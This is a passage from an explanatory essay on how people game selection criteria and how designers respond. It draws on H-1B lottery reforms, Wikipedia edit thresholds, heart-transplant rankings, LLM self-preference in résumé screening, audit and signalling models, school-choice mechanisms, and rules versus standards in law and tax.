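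In February 2024 the government changed the draw to count each person once, identified by passport. The Department of Homeland Security's *Weighted Selection Process for Registrants and Petitioners* (2025) describes the aim as giving each person the same chance, however many employers register them. USCIS (2024) reported the first results that spring.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible registrations | 758,994 | 470,342 |
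| People registered | about 446,000 | about 442,000 |
| Registrations per person | 1.70 | 1.06 |

Registrations fell by 38%, while the number of people hardly changed. If people had still averaged 1.70 registrations each, the total would have fallen by about 7,000. The drop in registrations per person accounts for the other 282,000, or 98% of the fall. The number of employers also stayed at about 52,000, so a loss of interest in the visa can't explain the fall.

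USCIS credits both the new draw and its enforcement, which included investigating firms, revoking approvals and referring cases for prosecution. The new draw was probably the main cause, because it made an extra entry worthless to everybody, including people with several honest offers, whereas investigations mainly deter firms that have colluded. Like Google's decision to ignore bad links, the new draw removed the reward for the trick, so USCIS no longer had to work out who was using it.

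### A lottery weighted by pay

The next change gave the lottery a different goal, which is to favour higher-skilled and higher-paid workers from the 2027 fiscal year. In USCIS's *DHS Changes Process for Awarding H-1B Work Visas*, a spokesman said employers had exploited the random draw to bring in workers at lower wages than they would pay Americans.

Each person now gets one to four entries, depending on how their salary compares with others in the same occupation and area. Mondaq's *Wage-Based Weighted H-1B Selection Process For The 2026 Lottery Implemented* gives the percentile at which each of the four wage levels begins. The last column below shows a person's chance of selection at each level if each entry had a 20% chance of being drawn.

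| Wage level | Starts at percentile | Entries | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 17th | 1 | 20% |
| II | 34th | 2 | 36% |
| III | 50th | 3 | 49% |
| IV | 67th | 4 | 59% |

Wage level is a proxy for skill, but it depends heavily on location. Mondaq's *USCIS Unveils Weighted H-1B Lottery Selection System* gives the example of a software engineer earning $130,000, which is level IV in Montgomery, Alabama, but level I in Boston. The engineer would therefore have four lottery entries in Montgomery and one in Boston for the same work and pay.

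Commenters on the draft rule expected employers to notice this and advertise remote jobs in low-wage areas. The Department of Homeland Security replied that the lowest wage level counts when somebody will work in several places, and that USCIS can deny a petition that gives a false location. These safeguards cover an engineer who works in Boston while claiming to live in Montgomery, but not one who moves to Montgomery and works from home, because his employer has followed the rule.

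The levels also create cut-offs. Level II in Boston starts at $131,082, so an employer offering $130,000 could double the engineer's entries by adding $1,082 to his salary. Mondaq's *Analyzing The FY 2027 Lottery Data* reports that employers who budgeted for higher wage levels were more successful in the draw, and advises others to consider doing the same. Such a raise is a small improvement if the goal is higher pay, but it changes only the score if the goal is skill. The government names both goals, so the rule alone isn't enough to determine whether the raise serves its purpose.

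A commenter warned that the old weakness could also work in reverse, with an employer registering several people for one vacancy. If each had a 20% chance, five registrations would give the employer a 67% chance of getting somebody. Counting each person once doesn't prevent this. The department says such registrations don't represent genuine job offers, which makes the practice a violation, but a large company with many similar vacancies could be hard to catch.

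When several employers register the same person, the lowest wage level among them sets how many entries that person gets. This stops a shell company from raising someone's chances with an inflated offer, but it means a second offer can never help and may hurt. If one company registers a developer at level III and another registers her at level I, she gets one entry instead of three, even if both offers are honest.

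Skilled people can also lose out where wage data are missing. Some occupations and areas have no official figures, and a job there may count as level I however much skill it requires. Some commenters wanted to exclude the lowest levels from the draw entirely, and the department gave this gap in the data as one reason for keeping them.

The first weighted draw took place in March 2026. SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, reports that registrations fell from 343,981 to 211,600, again by about 38%. Of those selected, only 17.7% were at the lowest wage level, and 71.5% had US advanced degrees, up from 57%.

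This fall is much harder to explain than the earlier one. In September 2025 the government imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B workers hired from abroad, and Bloomberg Law's *Employers Hit H-1B Worker Cap for Fiscal Year 2027, USCIS Says* (2026) confirms that the fee applied during the first weighted season. TRAC, a research organisation that analyses government data, had expected the fee and the weighting together to reduce participation. The larger share of US degrees fits either explanation, since many graduates of American universities are already in the country and exempt from the fee. Mondaq also mentions that the registration fee rose from $10 to $215, but that happened a year earlier, so it can't easily explain a new fall.

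Researchers could separate the effects of the weighting and the fee by comparing registrations at each wage level for people inside and outside the United States. A fall at level I among people already in the country would suggest that the weighting was the cause, while a fall at every level among people abroad would suggest the fee. As of July 2026, USCIS had not released full data. Level I's share of those selected is also hard to interpret without its share of those who applied. The new kinds of gaming are therefore only predictions so far, and nobody can say how much of the fall the weighting explains.

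Later comparisons may be no easier. According to an October report to Congress, summarised in IANS's *US report flags sweeping H-1B restrictions* (2026), litigation has temporarily blocked the $100,000 fee, and the Department of Labor has proposed raising the entry-level wage floor from about the 17th percentile to the 34th. In August the Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) proposed another fee, of $103,265, for every petition under the cap.

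### Counting people without a trusted list

The lottery could count each person once because USCIS could rely on passports, which governments issue after checking birth records, photographs and earlier passports. An online club that knows its applicants only by email address has no such check, so if it gives every member one vote, a person with ten addresses gets ten votes.

Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack, after a book about a woman said to have many personalities. John Douceur of Microsoft Research analysed it in *The Sybil Attack* (2002). He considered a network in which each computer knows the others only through the messages they send, and asked how one of them could tell whether two names belong to two separate participants. There are three obvious tests, and each has a weakness:

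- **Make every name do some work at the same time**, such as solving a puzzle. An attacker with 50 times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can still keep up 50 names. A harder puzzle would shut out the honest participant before it stopped the attacker.
- **Test the names at different times.** The attacker can then use one computer to pass every test in turn, so there is no limit to the number of names.
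- **Ask accepted members to vouch for new ones.** Once the attacker has enough names inside, they can vouch for the rest.

Douceur concluded that without a central authority to certify identities, one participant can always pose as several, except under unrealistic assumptions about how evenly resources are spread and how well participants can coordinate. Such an attack may still not be worthwhile. If every identity costs $100 and a vote is worth $5, buying a second identity to vote again loses money.

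Relying on a trusted authority to identify people introduces other errors. Someone with two nationalities may hold two passports, so a club that counts people by passport must forbid using both and find a way to match them. People without documents can't prove that they are separate people. A club that requires a passport will therefore turn away some honest applicants along with the duplicates, and it will learn everybody's legal name.

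### Wikipedia's 500 edits

Wikipedia deliberately lets people edit under invented names, even though this allows one person to open many accounts. Invented names protect contributors who might face trouble at home for what they write. On disputed subjects, such as the Arab–Israeli conflict, the English-language site restricts editing to accounts with "extended confirmed" status. The software normally grants this status once an account is 30 days old and has made 500 edits.

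The rule is meant to keep throwaway accounts and people who don't yet know the site's customs out of its most heated articles. Time and edits are proxies for experience and commitment. Someone who only wants the status can add a space to one page, remove it, and repeat. At 30 seconds an edit, 500 edits take a little over four hours.

A person with ten accounts must make ten times as many edits, which takes about 42 hours, but the 30-day waiting period can run for all the accounts at once. A longer waiting period would therefore delay an organised group without adding much to its work, while a higher edit count would mean more work for both the group and honest newcomers. Wikipedia requires approval for automated editing, so using an unapproved bot to make the edits would count as breaking the rules rather than gaming them.

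Wikipedia's editors responded mainly by using judgement rather than by raising the number of edits required. Their policy on gaming, which Hill quotes, covers people who use the site's rules "in bad faith to thwart the aims of Wikipedia", and this includes making trivial edits to gain permissions. Administrators can remove the status from accounts that earned it this way, and the owner may then have to build a record of useful edits and ask for it back. Administrators have to infer bad faith from an account's history, such as 500 meaningless edits followed within the hour by a first edit to an article on Gaza.

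The pattern isn't always clear, because a newcomer who corrects commas in 500 articles also makes tiny edits very fast, and those corrections are useful. If he then turns to a disputed subject, an administrator has to decide whether he made the edits to improve the encyclopedia or only to raise his edit count. A historian who has made 40 excellent edits and doesn't want to make 460 more can't edit the restricted articles, though she can propose changes on their discussion pages.

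Wikipedia's public log of user permissions records each removal, so anyone can count how often administrators revoke the status. That count would include only the gaming they detected and would leave out useful newcomers who gave up. *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts* (2021), by Benjamin Mako Hill and Aaron Shaw, suggests that the loss of newcomers could matter more. It examined 136 wikis that had begun to require people to log in before editing, which is a lower barrier. The requirement deterred much low-quality editing, but most of the contributions it deterred were of higher quality. Those wikis were smaller than Wikipedia and the barrier applied to every page, so the result doesn't carry over directly to a limited set of disputed articles.

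### Balloon pumps and donor hearts

Until 2018 the US waiting list for donor hearts had three broad levels of urgency, and most patients were in the highest. On October 18 of that year the national transplant network introduced a new ranking that depended partly on the treatment a patient was receiving. *Outcomes of extracorporeal membrane oxygenation following the 2018 adult heart allocation policy* reports that patients on a balloon pump or ECMO (a machine outside the body that takes over the work of the heart and lungs) moved up, while stable patients with an implanted pump, who could live outside hospital, moved down.

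A balloon pump sits in the body's main artery and helps move blood by inflating while the heart rests and deflating as it contracts. Under the new rules, a patient with a balloon pump can qualify for status 2, the second-highest of six levels, if they also meet strict limits on blood pressure and flow.

The goal is to give hearts first to the patients who would otherwise die soonest. Treatment is a reasonable proxy for urgency, because sicker patients usually need more support. But doctors choose the treatment, so they partly control how their patients are ranked. A patient who could safely wait without a pump but receives one to improve their ranking would satisfy the rule without serving its purpose. The doctor may be honest about everything and want only to help her patient.

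Balloon pump use rose sharply. *Survival trends in heart transplant patients supported on ECMO and IABP* compares transplants before and after the change, using national records from 2013 to 2021. The odds that a patient had a balloon pump at the time of transplant were 5.36 times as high after the change (95% interval 4.99 to 5.76). The share of patients with pumps rose by a smaller factor than the odds. If 6% had pumps before, for instance, about 25% would have them afterwards. The share on ECMO rose from 1.4% to 5.8%. *Bridging Over Troubled Waters*, a review of the research, reports that the use of balloon pumps as a bridge to transplant increased by more than 300%.

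Part of this increase would have happened even if doctors had not changed any treatments. Suppose 100 of 1,000 waiting patients have pumps and 300 hearts become available. If the network ignored treatment, about 30 recipients, or 10%, would have pumps. If it put patients with pumps first, all 100 would receive hearts, and the share would be 33% because the rule chose the patients it was meant to choose.

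A smaller group of patients provides better evidence that doctors responded to the ranking. *Impact of the new heart allocation policy* examined people with congenital heart disease or with heart muscle that is unusually stiff or thick. Mechanical support generally doesn't help these patients, so the rules gave them special exceptions. Most joined the list at status 4 but tended to be at status 2 when they received a heart, apparently because of balloon pumps and not the exceptions. Some had no doubt become sicker while they waited. But if a device does little for these patients and doctors still use it, its effect on their place in the queue is a likely reason.

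Even this doesn't show that the hearts went to the wrong people. Transplant rates rose for patients with congenital disease or stiff heart muscle, waits became shorter, and short-term results after surgery did not get worse. The rules may have ranked these patients too low because the standard devices don't suit them. If so, the pump corrected a wrongful rejection, getting around the criterion without defeating its goal.

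The competing explanation is that care improved. *Waitlist mortality and post transplant survival* found that fewer high-urgency patients who were not on ECMO died or deteriorated on the waiting list after the change, while survival three years after transplant stayed about the same. Its explanations include better targeting of the sickest patients and new technology that kept more of them fit for surgery. *Bridging Over Troubled Waters* adds that balloon pumps are easy to use and doctors can now insert them near the shoulder, so patients can walk during a long wait. It also mentions bias among doctors as a possible cause.

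The timing suggests that new technology was not the main cause of the rise in pump use. Use had grown slowly before October 2018 and then jumped, whereas new techniques usually spread over several years. Several research groups also found that the use of implanted pumps on the waiting list fell at the same time. Doctors seem to have switched from a treatment that had lost priority to one that had gained it.

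The change has medical risks as well as possible benefits. According to *Contemporary Mechanical Support Devices for Temporary and Long-Term Applications*, a trial of 600 patients in shock after a heart attack found no significant difference in 30-day mortality between those with a balloon pump (39.7%) and those without (41.3%). Those patients were not waiting for transplants, so the trial doesn't show that the pump is useless for supporting patients until a transplant. In a registry of 16,909 patients with balloon pumps, 0.9% had a major loss of blood supply to a limb and 1.4% had major bleeding. If doctors insert a pump only to improve a patient's ranking, these risks are part of the rule's social burden.

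In 2023 the network approved a change requiring evidence that drug treatment was inadequate before a balloon pump can qualify a patient for status 2. This makes an unnecessary pump harder to justify, but doctors also decide which drugs to give and when to call them inadequate. An audit by independent cardiologists who didn't know when each patient was treated could show how many pumps were needed.

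### Résumés read by the model that wrote them

Many employers now use language models to read job applications, and many applicants use the same models to write them. Employers want to interview the best-qualified people. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) examines whether a model prefers résumés it wrote itself.

The researchers took 2,245 résumés written before generative AI became common, had several language models produce new versions of each, and then asked the models to choose between versions. On a scale where zero means no preference, the major models' bias towards their own version over the human one ranged from 67% to 82%, even after the researchers controlled for content quality. Preferences between models were less consistent. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own résumés by 69% over Llama 3.3's and by 28% over GPT-4o's, while GPT-4o and Llama showed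 no steady preference for their own over another model's.

Xu and colleagues then simulated hiring in 24 occupations. Applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own résumés. The advantage was largest in business fields such as sales and accounting, and smaller in agriculture and the arts.

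Most of the resulting errors are wrongful rejections. Suppose 100 equally qualified people compete for 20 interviews, and half of them use the employer's model to write their résumés. If this makes them 60% more likely to get an interview, their chance is 24.6%, compared with 15.4% for the others. The people who wrote their own résumés get between seven and eight interviews on average, instead of the ten they would get in a fair draw. If everyone uses the model, each person's chance returns to 20%, and the employer reads 100 résumés in the same style.

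The preference is less surprising given a 2024 study by Panickssery and others, which found that models better at recognising their own writing also favoured it more. Xu and colleagues cite this study and use its finding to design two fixes. One instructs the model to ignore where a résumé came from and consider only its substance. The other takes a majority vote between the main model and smaller ones that are worse at recognising its writing. The fixes reduced the bias against human writers by 17% to 63%, depending on the model, so much of it often remained.

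Help with writing isn't always gaming. Xu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wiles and others, which found that algorithmic help improved the writing in jobseekers' résumés and increased hiring. A clearer résumé can show an employer a real skill that a clumsy one hides. The advantage Xu and colleagues measured is different because it persists when the content is equally good. But their models date from 2023 and 2024 and their shortlists were simulated, so the size of the effect in real hiring in late 2026 is uncertain.

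These results support only a weak form of Hill's claim that anybody could get into the club, without lying, by running a bot. A bot can raise an applicant's chances without changing any facts, and the applicant doesn't have to know the employer's criteria, only which model the employer uses. But in the example above, three out of four people who used the right model still got no interview. The simulation compared people with the same qualifications, so it doesn't show that a better style can make up for a missing degree. An interviewer may also notice what the résumé left out.

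A bot is most useful where the rule depends only on text that the applicant supplies. It could be used to write 500 plausible edits for a Wikipedia account if nobody checked whether a person had made them. It could also be used to find the city that gives an H-1B applicant the most entries, but it can't supply a real job there or a second identity that a passport office would accept. A doctor could use it to work out that a balloon pump would move her patient up the list, but the patient would still have to undergo the procedure.

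## Responses other than a more detailed rule

USCIS removed the advantage of extra H-1B entries by counting each person once, without needing a better definition of a genuine job offer. Rule-writers who keep finding cases that meet the criteria but not their purpose can often do something similar, changing what surrounds the criteria instead of adding to them. They can check what applicants claim, rely on features that unwanted applicants find harder to produce, use a procedure in which a false answer doesn't help, or let someone decide cases according to the rule's purpose.

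### Audits that make faking too risky

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, model a decision-maker who chooses both a scoring rule and how often checks will catch a fake on each feature. An applicant who is caught loses the acceptance and may also pay a penalty. The stakes are the difference between being accepted and being caught. Faking stops being worthwhile when

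chance of detection × stakes ≥ gain from faking.

The gain is what the applicant saves by faking instead of qualifying honestly.

In one example, a lender scores people on income, a credential and the assets they report. One applicant is a point short. She can earn the credential at a cost of 0.6, inflate her income for 0.3 or overstate her assets for 0.2. Acceptance is worth 1 to her and being caught is worth −1, so she loses 2 if she is caught instead of accepted. The table shows the cost of each fake plus the expected loss from detection.

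| Chance of detection | Overstate assets | Inflate income | Earn the credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 40% | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.6 |

She overstates her assets at a rate of 5% but earns the credential at 40%, although the scoring rule and the honest effort required are the same. A rate of 20% would have been just enough, because the expected loss of 0.4 equals what she saves by faking.

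The lender has to check every feature the applicant might fake. If it caught 40% of false asset figures but only 5% of false incomes, she would overstate her income. She also needs an honest way to qualify that she can afford. If the credential cost 1.5, which is more than acceptance is worth, the lender would have to catch 40% of fakes to stop her from faking, and she would then give up instead of improving.

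Audits can keep a feature useful when a stricter cut-off can't. In the earlier example, the club could raise its cut-off to 80 because qualified people could add points too. But if a feature has a maximum that qualified people already reach, others may be able to fake their way to it, and a higher cut-off would then exclude everyone. Without audits, the designer may have to drop the feature, however well it predicts quality among honest people.

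Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that it is usually best to leave some gaming in place, because people differ in how much they lose when caught. Suppose 300 people would each gain 0.4 by faking. If caught, a third of them would lose 4, a third would lose 2 and a third would lose 1, so stopping each group takes a detection rate of 10%, 20% and 40% respectively. Each faker does harm worth 1, and each percentage point of detection costs 6. Raising detection from 10% to 20% costs 60 and stops 100 fakers, which prevents harm worth 100. Raising it from 20% to 40% costs 120 but prevents only another 100 in harm, so the auditor should stay at 20%, and the remaining fakers are not evidence that the audit has failed.

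More auditing can also do harm, because checks sometimes flag honest people. Suppose that checks catch 20% of fakes and wrongly flag 2% of honest applicants, and that doubling the checks doubles both rates. If a 20% chance of being caught already deters every faker, doubling the checks only adds 20 false accusations for every 1,000 honest applicants. If the penalties are severe enough, honest people stop applying.

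A 2% chance of losing 20 deters a faker as well as a 20% chance of losing 2, and it needs far fewer checks. But someone who is wrongly accused then loses 20 instead of 2. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti assume that the harm of a false accusation grows faster than the penalty, since a large loss may ruin somebody who could absorb ten small ones. A company that doesn't bear this harm will therefore choose harsher penalties and fewer checks than would be best for everyone.

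Their use of "gaming" includes false reports, which the club could expose by checking the facts, but that wouldn't catch the five-minute visitor, whose attendance sheets are accurate. The club would have to check whether he served its goal, for instance by asking event organisers whether he helped, much as the outcome check in He's simulation looked for actual harm. Punishing somebody who broke no rule is also hard to defend. The club could avoid this problem by announcing in advance that membership is provisional for a year and will be renewed only for people who have helped.

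### Features that cost unwanted people more

A designer may be able to choose features that make an audit unnecessary. The classic model is in *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973). In the model, an employer can't observe how productive applicants are before hiring them. Half the applicants produce 1 and half produce 2. Education doesn't increase their output, but each unit of it costs the less productive applicants 1 and the more productive ones 0.5, counting effort as well as money.

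Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Meeting the requirement would cost a less productive applicant 1.5 and leave him with 0.5, so he takes the lower wage. It costs a more productive applicant only 0.75, which leaves her with 1.25, so she gets the education. The employer then finds that educated workers do produce 2 and has no reason to change the rule. Any requirement between 1 and 2 separates the groups equally well.

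If education were an equal burden for both groups, they would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing. Making a criterion harder for everybody therefore does not necessarily improve it. A $200 joining fee costs a keen helper as much as a social climber, and it may deter the helper if she has less money. Three Saturdays of supervised work at events are a better test because they are less of a burden for people who enjoy helping.

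Even a signal that works can be wasteful. In Spence's example, raising the requirement from 1.1 to 1.9 sorts people no better, but the more productive group keeps 1.05 instead of 1.45 after the cost of meeting it. If nobody could signal, the employer would pay everyone the average of 1.5, which is more than either group keeps at any requirement that separates them. In lecture notes at MIT, the economist David Autor concludes that a market can produce too much information, because people will pay to reveal something even when revealing it costs more than it is worth to society. Spence accepts that real sorting also helps put the right people in the right jobs, a benefit his example leaves out.

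A requirement can also stay in place after it has stopped conveying information about applicants. Suppose the employer believes that people with less than 0.4 units of education are all unproductive, and that the rest are the usual mixture of more and less productive people. It pays 1 to the first group and 1.5 to the second. Everyone then acquires 0.4 units, because the extra pay exceeds the cost even for the less productive. The employer never meets an applicant without the education, so it sees nothing that contradicts its belief. It could test the belief by hiring a few people who don't meet the requirement.

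### Less weight on features that people can inflate

Sometimes the designer can't separate people by how hard a feature is for them to acquire, and has to work with data that some of them have inflated. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) shows why the designer can do better by giving such data less weight than their apparent predictive value would justify.

In one model, a search engine sees a score for each site that combines its relevance with how much its owner has optimised it. Owners optimise more when the ranking depends more on the score. If they all did so equally, the engine could subtract the same amount from every score. But some owners are more skilled or have more money to spend, so the engine can't tell a relevant site from a well-optimised one.

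The engine estimates relevance by multiplying the score by a weight. In the paper's numerical case, relevance and skill at gaming are unrelated and vary equally. The errors below follow from the paper's formula, provided the engine corrects for average inflation. The engine would get an error of 1 if it gave every site the same estimate.

| Policy | Weight | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the score | 0 | 1.00 |
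| Commit to the best weight | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| Refit until the weight stops changing | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Keep the weight that was right before anyone gamed it | 1 | 1.00 |

An engine that gives the score the same weight as before the gaming began does no better than one that ignores it. Refitting the weight to current data removes most of the error. A weight slightly below the refitted value of 0.68 does better still, because the small cut loses little of the information in the current data and also reduces gaming, which makes the data more informative. BM25, an older formula, also reduces the reward for inflating a score, by limiting how much a repeated word can count.

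The designer has to keep to the lower weight of 0.59. At that weight, owners game less and the scores become more reliable, so the new data appear to justify a weight of 0.74, but raising the weight to that level will bring the gaming back. Competition makes restraint harder, since a bank that underuses credit data will lose business to one that doesn't. Frankel and Kartik suggest that government intervention could help in such a market.

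The argument assumes that skill at gaming has no value to the designer. A university might want students who are good at preparing for tests, because the same skill helps in later courses. If the university values that skill enough, it may do better to give the score more weight, not less.

### Procedures in which honest answers pay

School assignment raises a different difficulty because families can misreport their own preferences. Until 2005, Boston asked families to rank schools and then filled places in rounds. In the first round, each school considered only the pupils who had listed it first and admitted them in order of priority. Any places left went to pupils who had listed the school second, and so on. Admissions in each round were final.

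Suppose three schools have one place each.

| Pupil | Real order of preference |
|---|---|
| Ana | Park, River, Station |
| Ben | Park, River, Station |
| Cara | River, Station, Park |

Park's priority order is Ben, Ana, Cara, and River's is Ana, Cara, Ben. If everyone answers honestly, Park takes Ben and River takes Cara in the first round. Ana has the highest priority at River, but it is already full, so she goes to Station. River would have taken her if she had pretended to like it best.

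Ergin and Sönmez (2003), in *Games of School Choice among Boston Students*, conclude that ranking schools honestly is rarely in a pupil's best interest under this rule. *When do Reforms meet fairness concerns in school admissions?* (2020) describes the same problem in Chicago, where people complained that schools rejected high-scoring children because of how the children had ordered their choices. In China, where several provinces used the rule for university admissions, one parent said that a top pupil missed his first choice, found his second and third choices full, and had to repeat his final year.

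The deferred acceptance procedure, which Boston adopted as a replacement, keeps every place provisional until the end:

1. Ana and Ben apply to Park, and Cara applies to River. Park provisionally keeps Ben and rejects Ana. River provisionally keeps Cara.
2. Ana applies to River. She has priority over Cara, so River keeps Ana and rejects Cara.
3. Cara applies to Station, which has a place. Nobody is now without a school, so the places become final.

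Ana gets River even though she truthfully ranks Park first. Ranking Park first doesn't hurt her chance at River, because her priority there still counts after Park rejects her. The procedure is strategy-proof for pupils, which means that no pupil can do better by giving a false ranking.

The old rule had favoured families who understood it. *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues, 2006) reports that the city's own guide advised parents to consider less popular schools for a better chance of their "first choice", and that a parents' group shared tactics. One tactic was never to rank a school second if it would have more first-choice applicants than places, since it would be full after the first round. Of 15,135 pupils, 2,910 ranked such schools both first and second, and 782 of them ended up without a place. At least 63 would have got a school on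 their list if they had left out their second choice. This is a lower bound on the harm, because families can make many other mistakes that the data don't reveal.

The old rule also looked better than it was. Between 77% and 86% of pupils in the main entry years got the school they had listed first, but some of them had listed a school because they could get into it. In the three-pupil example, if Ana lists River first under the old rule, she, Ben and Cara go to the same schools as under deferred acceptance. Yet two of the three would appear to get their first choice under the old rule, compared with one under deferred acceptance.

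Making the rule strategy-proof leaves some pupils worse off. Cara, who answered honestly throughout, gets her favourite school under the old rule if Ana is honest too, but her second choice under deferred acceptance. Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm (2020), in *Playing on a Level Field*, find that in large school systems with broad priority groups, many honest and many strategic pupils prefer the old rule, while many others prefer deferred acceptance. Because deferred acceptance respects everyone else's priorities, it can also leave two pupils who would both gain by swapping schools. Top trading cycles, another strategy-proof procedure, avoids this by letting pupils trade their priorities, but a pupil may then lose a place to someone with lower priority at that school.

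### What honest rankings leave open

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s, limits how far this approach can go. It covers procedures that take everyone's ranking and choose one outcome without using chance. If at least three outcomes can win, people may hold any ranking, and nobody can ever gain by misreporting, then the procedure is a dictatorship, in which one person's favourite always wins.

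For example, a panel of seven chooses one of three applicants by simple vote. Three members prefer Xu, two prefer Yusuf, and two prefer Zoe, then Yusuf. Honest votes elect Xu. If Zoe's two supporters vote for Yusuf instead, he wins four to three, which they prefer. Another voting method could prevent this, but the theorem guarantees that under any method except a dictatorship, some other set of rankings will give somebody a reason to misreport.

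The theorem doesn't apply to deferred acceptance because pupils can't hold just any ranking of the possible outcomes. Each pupil is assumed to care only about their own school, not about where others go. Other restrictions on preferences can also help. Suppose three members want a club fee of $10, $20 and $50, and each prefers a fee closer to their own figure. If the club charges the middle figure, the member who wants $50 gains nothing by asking for $100, but if it charges the average, asking for $100 raises the fee from about $27 to $43.

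Strategy-proof procedures remove the incentive to misstate preferences, but people can still game the facts that determine priority. Most Boston schools gave priority to pupils with a sibling there and, for half the places, to those living within walking distance. A family could gain as much under deferred acceptance as under the old rule by renting a flat near a popular school for a year, which the rule allows, or by falsely giving a grandparent's address as its own.

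Limiting how many schools families can list also brings back tactics. Boston had let families list only five, so a family with six popular favourites would have to decide which one to drop for a safer choice. Schools that choose their own pupils may also misreport their preferences. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues note that no procedure can be strategy-proof for such schools while ensuring that no school and pupil would both prefer each other to the match they got. Boston avoided this problem because the city set the priorities centrally.

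### Rules and standards

In law, a rule fixes in advance what people must do, while a standard states a purpose that someone applies to each case afterwards. *The governance misspecification problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, gives a speed limit of 55 miles per hour as an example of a rule and "drive safely" as an example of a standard. The speed limit forbids some safe driving and permits some dangerous driving, but drivers and police find it much easier to apply.

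The article calls a legal rule misspecified when it depends on a proxy that doesn't serve the rule's purpose. One of its examples is close to gaming in Hill's sense. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons in orbit. The Soviet Union then developed a missile that would enter an orbital path but come down before circling the Earth. On the usual reading, an object is in orbit only once it has completed a full circuit, so the missile complied with the treaty while defeating much of its purpose. A 1979 agreement explicitly named this kind of missile.

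A specific rule gives an adversary a precise target. After the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia modified two chips to fit the limits and sold the new versions there. The Commerce Department restricted those too a year later. Gina Raimondo, then the Commerce Secretary, said of any further chip redesigned to get around the limits, "I'm going to control it the very next day." Her promise was in effect a standard, to be enforced by quickly refining the rule.

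Louis Kaplow, a legal economist, explains in *Rules versus Standards* (1992) when a rule takes less work than a standard. Somebody has to work out what the law requires, either once before people act (a rule) or separately in each case (a standard). Suppose the club's panel needs 40 hours to write a detailed rule and 5 minutes to apply it to each application. A standard such as "will help to run our events" takes 2 hours to write, but 35 minutes to apply. The rule takes 38 hours longer to write and saves half an hour per application, so it saves time overall once there are more than 76 applications. Kaplow favours rules for frequent, similar cases and standards for rare, varied ones. He also warns against comparing a crude rule with a subtle standard, because rules can be detailed too.

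Gaming complicates this calculation because it can make a rare situation common. Drafters may leave a situation out of a rule because it hardly ever arises, but once people discover that they can benefit from the loophole, they create the situation deliberately. David Weisbach made this point about tax in *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999), and argued that a general standard against abuse allows the rules to stay simple. The rules can cover ordinary cases, and the standard can cover those that comply with the rules but defeat their purpose.

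*The governance misspecification problem* recommends stating a rule's purpose in its text, so that courts and officials can interpret the rule's proxies in light of that purpose. It concedes that there is little empirical evidence on whether purpose clauses work. It also recommends regular reviews of whether a rule still serves its purpose, though agencies often treat these as a formality. Some laws use almost no proxies. The Sherman Act, the basis of American competition law, forbids contracts in restraint of trade and has left courts to decide what that covers.

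### A tax case

Many countries have a general anti-avoidance rule, which is a standard despite its name. It lets the tax authority cancel the benefit of an arrangement that complies with the specific provisions but abuses their purpose. The Supreme Court of Canada's 2023 decision in *Deans Knight Income Corp. v. Canada* shows both the strength of this standard and the main objection to it.

The company had failed as a drug developer and had about C$90 million in unused losses and other deductions. Canadian law lets a business set old losses against later profits, but restricts this once somebody acquires control of the company, meaning enough votes to elect a majority of the board. An investor called Matco bought a debt that it could convert into only 35% of the votes. In return, the company agreed to get Matco's consent for almost everything it did. Matco then arranged for the company to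 raise C$100 million from the public and enter the bond investment business, where it used the deductions to shelter its profits from tax.

Nobody had acquired control as the statute defined it. Seven of the eight judges still ruled against the company, because the agreement had given Matco the functional equivalent of control and the provision was meant to stop outsiders from buying a company to use its losses. Justice Côté dissented, arguing that Parliament had deliberately chosen a clear test based on votes and that the majority had replaced it with an uncertain one. The trial judge had also sided with the company, so experienced judges disagreed about what the provision's purpose forbade.

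Until 2024, a Canadian taxpayer who lost such a case generally had to pay the tax and interest but no special penalty. Suppose a scheme saves $100 in tax and costs $10 to set up. Ignoring interest, it was worth trying unless the chance of losing exceeded 90%. In 2024 Canada added a penalty of 25% of the tax benefit, with an exception for arrangements that the taxpayer discloses. The penalty lowers the break-even chance to 90/125, or 72%. As with an audit, if people who lose under a standard only have to give back the gain, they may still find it worthwhile to test the standard's limits.

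### Objections to human judgement

Unpredictable judgments are a problem even when nobody has a reason to cheat. In 2014 the organisers of NIPS, a large machine-learning conference, had two committees independently judge the same 166 papers. The committees disagreed on 43, and each rejected more than half of the papers the other accepted. Someone who must follow a standard may avoid harmless actions because they can't tell how a judge will see them. Google's reworded policy on site reputation had a similar effect on publishers, who could no longer be sure that overseeing a section would protect it.

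Judges can also be biased. In a study published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent about 5,000 invented résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with names common among white Americans received about 50% more replies than equivalent ones with names common among black Americans. A written rule can discriminate too, but outsiders can inspect it and test it on sample cases, whereas they may need thousands of decisions to detect the same bias in a panel.

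Applicants can game judges as well as rules. They can learn what an interviewer likes to hear, or find out which official is most lenient. Suppose three assessors would accept the same borderline application with probabilities of 20%, 40% and 60%. An applicant who can choose the assessor has a 60% chance, while random assignment reduces that to 40%. Published decisions also create precedents, and Kaplow observes that a precedent turns part of a standard into a rule. Adversaries can then study past decisions as they would study criteria. Keeping the decisions secret would slow them down, but it would have the drawbacks of any hidden rule and make bias harder to detect.

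### Drawing lots among qualified applicants

When more people qualify than there are places, most selectors rank them and take the highest scorers. Every extra point can then matter, so even clearly qualified people have a reason to inflate their scores. A partial lottery sets a minimum score and draws at random among everyone who meets it. Scoring above the minimum brings no advantage, and meeting it brings only a chance of a place.

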